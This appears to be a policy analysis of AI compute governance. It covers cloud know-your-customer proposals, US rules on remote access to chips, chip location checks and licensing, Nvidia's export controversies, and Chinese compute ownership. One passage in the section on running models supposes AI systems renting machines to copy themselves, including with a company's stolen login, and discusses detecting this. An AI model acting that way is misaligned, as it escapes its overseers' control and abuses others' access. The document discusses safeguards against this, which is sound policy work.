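The US government came closest to adopting the scheme in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained very large models. The proposal was meant to carry out part of Executive Order 14110. Other parts of the order had required labs to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

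Unlike the scheme Heim and colleagues wanted, the proposal covered foreign customers who rented very little computing power and did not cover American customers. It also allowed the government to restrict foreign customers' access only in response to malicious cyber activity, so officials could not have used it to stop a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be dangerous.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the executive order as revoked, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized its proposal. The revocation did not necessarily rule out the identity checks, because a 2021 order by President Trump against malicious cyber activity also gave them a legal basis.

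American lawmakers have since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies have worked on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators back a Senate version. The House bill went to the Senate's banking committee, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

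Without waiting for the new law, BIS put an interim rule into force on 19 November that reaches remote users through the export of the hardware, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the site will provide a large amount of compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

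The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which US export rules calculate by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, which would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed in the earlier example. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the 2023 and 2024 proposals, but it has no effect on an American lab that trains a dangerous model in the United States.

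The rule could still give hosts practice at the checks a safety regulator would need. They have to find out who owns a customer, whether that customer is buying for someone else, and how much compute it uses across linked data centres. They also have to know something about the customer's work, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems unless they incorporate generative AI. Companies that use this exemption must report it to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

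In Europe, the main safety duties fall on developers. The EU's AI Act gives them extra obligations if a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari describes the British approach as voluntary and still developing. Cloud providers can go further on their own by writing safety conditions into their terms of service, but a lab with many suppliers could then look for the least demanding one.

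### Can a host police a lab it invests in?

Under the scheme, Amazon or Google might have to report a lab it partly owns, and SpaceX might have to report its largest customer. Heim and colleagues warn that a host and a lab with close ties could agree to file false reports. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and limits on the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

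Banks have a similar conflict because they earn money from the customers they check. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks followed them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. This suggests that self-interested companies will check their customers if they expect to be punished for failing to. Fines for cloud providers would have to be much larger, though, because SpaceXAI earns $500,000 in about seven minutes at the full rate in its contract with Anthropic.

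A host that competes with a lab has the opposite temptation, to report too much or suspend too quickly. A government could limit both problems by asking the host mainly for facts an inspector can check, such as how many chips the lab used and for how long, and by letting a regulator decide whether to suspend, except in an emergency.

### Labs that are their own hosts

Google DeepMind, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI belong to companies with their own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the three had about half of the compute available to the five leading labs at the end of 2025. A rule that applied only when one company rented machines to another would not cover most of that compute.

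Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, so Google couldn't avoid them by saying DeepMind was not a customer. Egan and Heim expected the US government would probably need new legal authority for this.

The law can close this gap, but the regulator would no longer have two independent reports of a run to compare. A register of chip sales would show how many chips the company owns, but not whether it had started one large run or several small ones.

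### Splitting a run between hosts

After American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began breaking large sums into smaller ones. A lab could similarly divide a training run between hosts. It would need six hosts to keep the run of 5 × 10^26 operations below 10^26 at each one.

Heim and colleagues argue that a lab would usually have to split a training run among more than ten hosts to evade the threshold. They reason that a government would set the threshold just above existing models and that each new generation needs about ten times as much compute. But this protection disappears if the threshold stays the same while models grow, because many runs will then be only slightly above it. For example, a lab could divide a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations between two hosts.

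Splitting a training run across sites has also become technically easier. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model and combine the copies occasionally, so chips at different sites no longer have to exchange results after every step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that these methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, exchanged updates over the internet only once every 38 minutes, so a host that looked for constant traffic between sites would miss such a run.

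Models trained this way have so far performed worse than others of similar size, and the methods don't reduce the total number of chips a lab needs. A small group is therefore unlikely to train a frontier model in secret for now. The leading labs are a more immediate problem, because some already spread their work over several hosts for commercial reasons, so no single host can see all of it.

Hosts could use private set intersection to compare their customer lists, which lets two companies see the names they have in common without revealing the others. They could also track how fast a customer uses compute, as well as the total, to spot one part of a larger training run. Egan and Heim note that antitrust law may restrict such cooperation between competitors, although US authorities have said that sharing information about cyber threats is generally acceptable. A regulator could avoid much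 of the antitrust problem by collecting the figures from each host and adding them up itself.

That would still fail if one of the hosts was in a country outside the scheme. It would also do little against fully decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute machines and no central organisation runs the project. Nobody had achieved this when Kryś and colleagues wrote, but several start-ups were working towards it.

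### Privacy and foreign customers

The records needed for the scheme contain little information about individuals and mostly show how many chips a large company rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law mainly protects people rather than companies. They suggest that hosts could pass on detailed records only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

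Foreign labs have more reason to worry, since a report about a training run could reveal their plans to a government that wants its own companies to win. American surveillance law already gives officials access to some cloud data. In 2022 the government used it to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

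Heim and colleagues propose that an American cloud provider could report on a French lab to the French government, which would share some of the information with Washington. That seems workable between allies, but only if France runs a similar scheme. Otherwise, labs that dislike the checks could move to a country without them. The United States could require countries to join the scheme to get access to advanced chips, but this might encourage them to develop their own chips instead.

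### When running a model matters more than training it

Egan and Heim limited their scheme to training. Ansari argues that this leaves a growing gap, because a developer can also improve a model's results by giving it more compute per answer. The model can then reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model used more compute per answer. At the speed assumed above, 10^24 operations would take about 320 H100s 90 days, and thousands of companies could afford to rent a cluster of that size.

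Cloud providers can also help after a model is trained, because they run finished models as well as training new ones. The amount of compute a model uses gives some idea of how many copies are running and how fast they work. If usage rises suddenly, the provider could ask the customer what has changed.

Finding out who is using the model is harder. Amazon knows that Anthropic rents its machines, but it doesn't necessarily know which people and programs send requests to Claude through Anthropic's own service. Those requests are short, numerous and often private. Checking them individually would be much more intrusive than counting the chips in a training run, and the lab is better placed to do it.

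Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor running models, verify claims about them or enforce rules on them. Commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a government that runs a model itself and wants to hide what it is doing. Cloud providers also have no control over open-weight models that people run on their own hardware.

Identity checks could also help if AI systems become able to rent machines for themselves. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud providers verify that a legitimate legal entity is behind every large order, so that a system trying to copy itself could not simply open an account. A system using a real company's stolen login would pass that check, so the provider would have to detect it by its unusual use of compute.

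## Chipmakers as enforcers of export and safety rules

A lab that runs its own data centre has no cloud company to check it, but unless it designs its own chips, it still has to buy them from a chipmaker. Governments already use chip sales as a point of control. American export rules restrict which chips Nvidia can sell to China, and the company has to screen its buyers to comply. No comparable rule makes a chipmaker responsible for whether its customers train their models safely.

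### What a chipmaker can do before and after a sale

Before a sale, a chipmaker can investigate the buyer, attach conditions or refuse to sell. Huang told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia has a global team that evaluates potential sales and looks for red flags. An obvious red flag would be a new company that orders far more chips than its buildings can power. Nvidia also keeps a "no sell" list of companies it won't supply.

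Enforcing conditions on a sale is harder for a chipmaker than refusing the sale. Nvidia has warned neoclouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. To check compliance, Nvidia would have to rely on each neocloud to know who its customers really are and report them honestly.

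If a chipmaker can't tell honest buyers from smugglers, it can stop supplying a whole region, though this also leaves lawful buyers there without chips. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose its GPU buyers, which would help his government look for illegal re-exports itself.

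A chipmaker has much less influence after delivery. It can inspect the site or withhold repairs, spare parts and software updates, but installed chips can keep working for a long time without them. To do more, the chipmaker needs a way to locate the chips or stop them from running.

### Timing a signal to locate a chip

A location check uses a secret key stored in the chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is different each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

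No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ c · t / 2

where d is the distance, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 km per second) and t is the time for the round trip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away. It is probably much closer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign.

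Whether 1,500 km is precise enough depends on where the server is. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip's reply to a server there would rule out China only if it took less than a millisecond.

A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than a signal traveling at the speed of light. The smuggler would have to copy the key out of the chip to fake a nearby location. The test is weaker if the server assumes ordinary internet speeds to get a more precise estimate, because a faster private connection could then make a distant chip look close. Honest owners with slow connections may also fail the test, so a late reply justifies inspecting the site but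 doesn't prove smuggling.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that the software for such checks needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could sign the replies. A version built into the hardware, with strong protection against tampering, would need more research.

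### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already sells chips that work with a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs an open-source program that collects data about the chips in its servers and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the tool can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from communication delays.

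On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can show American export officials where their chips are. It gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that refuse.

The tool covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time. Even if all of them were GB300s, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, well under half of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. A smuggler can also leave the software switched off. Nvidia would notice only if it expected the smuggled server to report and someone investigated when it didn't.

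The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced chips sent abroad. When US lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, replied in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, and Foster said its staff never put it in writing. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

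Nvidia had earlier resisted proposals to put tracking devices in its hardware, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that statement because customers install it themselves and can read its code, but this also makes it easier to avoid than a device built into the chip.

By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to vote on the bill, but has passed one every year for half a century.

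The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that one option is "periodic" inspection, which need not be unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is good, because a buyer who knew the inspection date could fill empty racks with borrowed servers. An inspector who counted machines without checking serial numbers would miss the substitution.

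The bill would help officials find smuggled chips but would not let anyone switch them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require companies to have a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would check its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

### Chips that need permission to run

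Engineers have proposed several ways to make a chip require a valid licence to work properly. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, the manufacturer spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each controls a piece of essential logic and has an allowance that shrinks as the chip runs. A valid licence renews the allowance. If the allowance runs out, the circuit disables its piece of logic, and the chip no longer works properly. Ten thousand such circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

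Researchers at RAND have described a gentler version, in which a chip without a valid licence slows to 1 percent of its normal speed. The 90-day training run on 161,000 H100s described earlier would then take about 25 years. Another proposal, region locking, would disable functions on a chip that couldn't prove it was in a permitted place.

None of this is ready for use against a determined opponent. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms such as counters for a chip's operations. Deploying them widely enough would take about four more years because new chips have to replace old ones, and millions of chips already in use would never have the mechanisms. If the work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's study came out, the mechanisms would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

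The political problems with chip licensing may be harder to solve than the technical ones. Whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI industry, so few governments would want to buy chips that depended on the US government's permission. A licence could instead require approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would share that power. A fault in the licensing system could also stop lawful work in many countries at once.

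### Nvidia's record with Megaspeed

Relying on chipmakers to police their own sales works only if they notice suspicious customers and act even when it costs them money. The best public test is Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought its chips. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling to China, according to NBC News reporting cited by Infobae. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate.

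Huang testified that he learned of government inquiries into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In June 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list. Yet in November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

When senators asked him about this in December 2026, Huang said that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He couldn't recall when he had learned about the ban and said he had heard the details behind it only that week. His account may be true, since a company can stop supplying a customer because of a suspicion it can't prove. But if it is, Nvidia's chief executive was reassuring the public without knowing why his lawyer had banned a major subject of the government's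 inquiries.

Huang also had an undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. This is a conflict of interest because Nvidia, the company he heads, has to decide whether to keep supplying Megaspeed. Huang says he never gave her confidential information and believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

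A chipmaker may know little about where its chips go after it sells them. In a later case, Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a data centre in Shanghai, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Even if Nvidia screens Gigabyte thoroughly, it can miss a smuggler two sales later unless Gigabyte tells it who the final buyer is and someone checks that the servers stay with that buyer.

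Nvidia said in October 2026 that authorities and the media had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already had. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the true amount is roughly two thirds of the compute that Chinese companies own through lawful channels. Both claims could be right, because Nvidia was referring to detected smuggling. At the Senate hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

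During a chip shortage, Nvidia has little financial reason to overlook a smuggler, because it can refuse a suspicious buyer and sell the same chips to someone else. The incentive grows when chips are plentiful. A $100 million sale at a 72 percent gross margin earns $72 million. If Nvidia had no other buyer and a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $720 million to make the sale a bad bet. A government that relies on sellers to enforce its rules therefore needs large fines, its own inspectors, or both, especially when the market is weak.

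### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's board had already opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Huang says he did not believe Alice Huang was an intelligence asset, and China's foreign ministry has called the espionage allegations unfounded.

On 17 November Nvidia's board created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson. It will meet at least four times a year and hire outside experts. The company's export compliance team began reporting directly to the committee as well as to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. This gives the team a way to raise a problem if the chief executive ignores it or is part of it.

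The committee's independence matters because four of Nvidia's directors have been on the board since the 1990s, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). Governance experts doubt that directors who stay that long remain independent. None of the four is on the new committee.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, days after its chair had said that it "does not intend" to bring him back, as Nolan reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia said the board was satisfied with Huang's candour and, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia didn't name the officials. Huang later told senators that President Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice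 President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board.

Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. The attorney general had not yet made a formal statement, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA (2026). Trump also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into export compliance, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026).

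The administration, which enforces the export rules, is a less convincing check on Nvidia because its senior officials helped bring back the head of the company it was investigating. Those officials may have had good reasons, but investigators now have to reach their own conclusions about a man the president has publicly cleared.

Several inquiries continue outside the White House's direct control. House committees questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. The Senate committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. California's attorney general has subpoenaed Nvidia to find out whether advanced chips or confidential information went to China and whether the company misled investors. The board's investigation is also still open.

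Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer. On 23 November it said the officer would report to a board committee on governance, but a week later it said the officer would report to the chief executive and the board. The second arrangement could still work, as long as the chief executive can't dismiss the officer or block a report.

### What would have to change for safety enforcement

An export official mostly needs to know where a chip is and who is using it. Checking the chip's location would not show a safety regulator that a training run in Texas was dangerous, because the regulator needs to know what the user is doing with the chip and whether the lab has met the conditions for doing it.

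| Tool | Use against smuggling | Use for safety rules | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening buyers | Refuse suspected smugglers | Refuse labs without a required approval | In use for exports |
| Software location check | Find chips in the wrong country | Help inspectors find undeclared clusters | Near-term |
| Counter for a chip's operations | Little | Help measure the size of a training run | Needs research and development |
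| Operating licence | Disable smuggled chips | Stop an unapproved run | Needs research and development |
| Limits on connections between chips | Make smuggled chips less useful for training | Prevent unapproved large clusters | Speculative |

Before chipmakers could enforce safety rules on AI labs, Congress would have to change the law. The Chip Security Act concerns chips sent abroad, while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Congress would have to extend the Act's duty to chips used at home and say what a lab must do before it can use them for a large training run. Without such a law, a chipmaker that refused to supply a lab on safety grounds would be applying its own policy, and the lab could try another supplier.

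A regulator would need to know which chips were working on the same run, as well as how many operations each chip performed. The H100 already counts its operations and the data it exchanges with other chips, which could help if the host cooperates. But Nvidia designed these counters for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's software could interfere with them.

Ansari argues that such systems don't have to be unbreakable. International nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records that reveal tampering, even though a government could break the seals. The same standard could work for chips if regulators inspected them and punished tampering. It would work less well against a lab that needed only a few weeks to finish a dangerous run.

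An operating licence like the one Foster has proposed could help enforce both export and safety rules. Officials could refuse to renew it if a chip had been smuggled or a lab had broken a safety rule. A refusal on safety grounds needs more evidence and a quicker appeal, since the lab may own the chips lawfully and have thousands of customers who depend on them.

Nvidia should not decide who gets a licence, because it has too much money at stake. If a safety order stopped OpenAI from using its Ohio campus and OpenAI then stopped paying rent, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion under its guarantee. Google would have a different conflict of interest, because it designs the chips its own lab trains on. A regulator could make that decision instead and leave the chipmakers to build the mechanism, while outside engineers check that it can't secretly exempt a favoured customer.

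## Who owns AI compute in China, and how the state directs it

Private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance own large fleets of AI chips, as do state-owned telecom carriers and local governments. Chinese labs also use some chips owned by foreign hosts in South-East Asia. The state directly controls only part of this hardware, but it influences where companies build, which projects get public money and which foreign chips enter the country.

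### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI counts all Chinese customers, including private companies, as one group and doesn't estimate how much each owns. Evidence on individual owners comes mostly from press reports and the companies themselves.

The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, the Financial Times reported. Many were probably H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules and which have about 15 percent of an H100's speed. If all of them were H20s, each company bought the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s, little more than half of what the first building at Lake Mariner holds.

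Alibaba and Baidu run clouds and also design chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's chip business has sold about 470,000 chips and Baidu's about 200,000, though together these have the computing power of only 96,000 Nvidia H100s. Alibaba also bought about 36 percent of Moonshot AI for roughly $800 million, reportedly paying part of that in cloud credits. DeepSeek depends less on the large clouds because the hedge fund behind it bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted their export.

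Huawei designs China's most widely used domestic AI chips, sells them to other companies and runs its own cloud. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Huawei could use the whole data centre for the training run described earlier, at the same efficiency, the run would take six months instead of 90 days.

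The three state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, together reported about 80 exaflops of AI compute at the end of 2024, equal to roughly 80,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Local governments own many smaller centres. Wuhan's centre opened in 2021 with Huawei chips and a capacity of 100 petaflops, or about 100 H100s.

The state also owns stakes in some private companies. A state-backed investor owns 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appoints one of its three directors. Observers usually connect this stake with control of online content. There is no public evidence that the director has influenced how ByteDance uses its chips.

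### Why estimates of China's share differ

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, measured by calculation speed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same Epoch AI data but measures electrical power, and gets about 11 percent. The share is higher by power because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Horinger has about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, while Epoch AI estimates 864 at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Speed is therefore the better guide to what Chinese developers can train.

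Both figures leave out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. ChinaTalk tried to include everything Chinese companies can use.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
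| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million H100e, or 14 percent of the roughly 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk author estimated the total from the compute needed to train and serve China's models and got nearly the same number. The agreement gives the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk is confident in it only to within an order of magnitude.

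A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. The comment doesn't specify the precision, so comparisons are loose, but if the official meant 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because researchers can verify only some of the clusters.

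Rented capacity is the hardest part to count. If ByteDance rents a cluster in Malaysia from Oracle, the chips appear under Oracle in a list of owners. Anyone who adds them to China's total has to subtract them from Oracle's or count them twice. Cloud companies also keep their customer lists private. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none of them gave a figure. ChinaTalk's estimate combines known clusters with a multiplier, largely a guess, for undiscovered ones.

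ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use much of this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and a foreign site. The same reader objected, and seems to be right, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the cluster. A developer in Beijing only has to send the training data and collect the finished model. China's restrictions on sending its citizens' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

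### Choosing where data centres go

In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and three other government bodies completed the plan for eight national computing hubs. The programme, called "East Data, West Computing", aims to move data processing from the crowded east to western regions with more land and cheaper electricity. A follow-up document in December 2023 set a target for the hubs to host at least 60 percent of new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

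*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the programme's national target for 2025 as 300 exaflops of 32-bit computing. The target includes ordinary computing, so meeting it would show little about China's capacity to train AI models.

Horinger belongs to the Inner Mongolia hub. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building was running by June 2025 and three were by August 2026. About 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly occupied, so the plan has attracted hardware there, although occupied racks can be idle.

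### Pooling spare capacity

Local governments built many AI centres in 2023 and 2024 without knowing who would use them. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of the newly built capacity was unused. Reuters later reported utilisation of 20 to 30 percent and a plan for a state-run service to sell the surplus. These press figures don't seem to include the capacity of ByteDance or Alibaba, which were short of chips at the time.

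The government's remedy is to connect the centres. In May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan to agree common standards by 2026 and link the country's public computing capacity by 2028. A small company in Shanghai could then run its model on spare chips in Gansu without negotiating with the centre there.

The network would be much less useful for training a frontier model. A hundred centres as large as Wuhan's original one would together equal only about 10,000 H100s, and many would have different chips. The centres would also have to exchange updates over long distances, which slows training or, with newer methods, has so far produced weaker models.

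### Vouchers and cheap electricity

Several cities give developers vouchers that pay part of their compute bills. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $90 million) in vouchers, enough to pay for about a tenth of the example training run, which would cost about $870 million. Vouchers can help a start-up adapt an existing model and bring some business to an idle data centre, but they are too small to determine who trains a frontier model.

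Some provinces also subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half after technology companies complained that domestic chips were expensive to run. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify.

A saving of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour would be worth about $90 million a year to a site like Horinger if its computing equipment ran at full power. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion. The subsidy makes up for some of the extra electricity that Chinese chips use, but not for engineers' time or the chips' lower speed.

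### Rules on which chips to buy

Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The government has not published the rule. According to Reuters, some projects stopped before construction began, including one in the north-west that had planned to use Nvidia's chips.

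This instrument works best on organisations that the state owns or funds. China Telecom announced in 2024 that it had trained two large models entirely on domestic chips. But a strict rule limits how much capacity those organisations can build. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory.

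Officials rely on informal instructions to private companies. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for China. The companies reportedly complied.

The instruction did not end their interest in similar products. An official can block a particular chip with a phone call, but the companies will look for another they are allowed to buy. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a Reuters report from October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price above $35 billion.

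### The H200: approved twice, then stopped

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the rule that followed in January. Nvidia could ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it shipped to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which faced a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

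The buyers also needed Beijing's permission. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* cites The Information's report that officials asked the three companies how many chips they wanted and what for. One proposal would have made companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

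The Chinese government was slow to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. The first approved deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

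By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to anonymous sources cited by CNA. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the Hong Kong stockpile would increase ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China by a third.

The size of the stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips. Kessler had said in July that hardly any had arrived by then. Either Nvidia still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong and had not yet recorded their sale, or the sources' figure is too high.

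Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that "we are no longer shipping" these licensed products to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason and, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had left the products out of its sales forecast.

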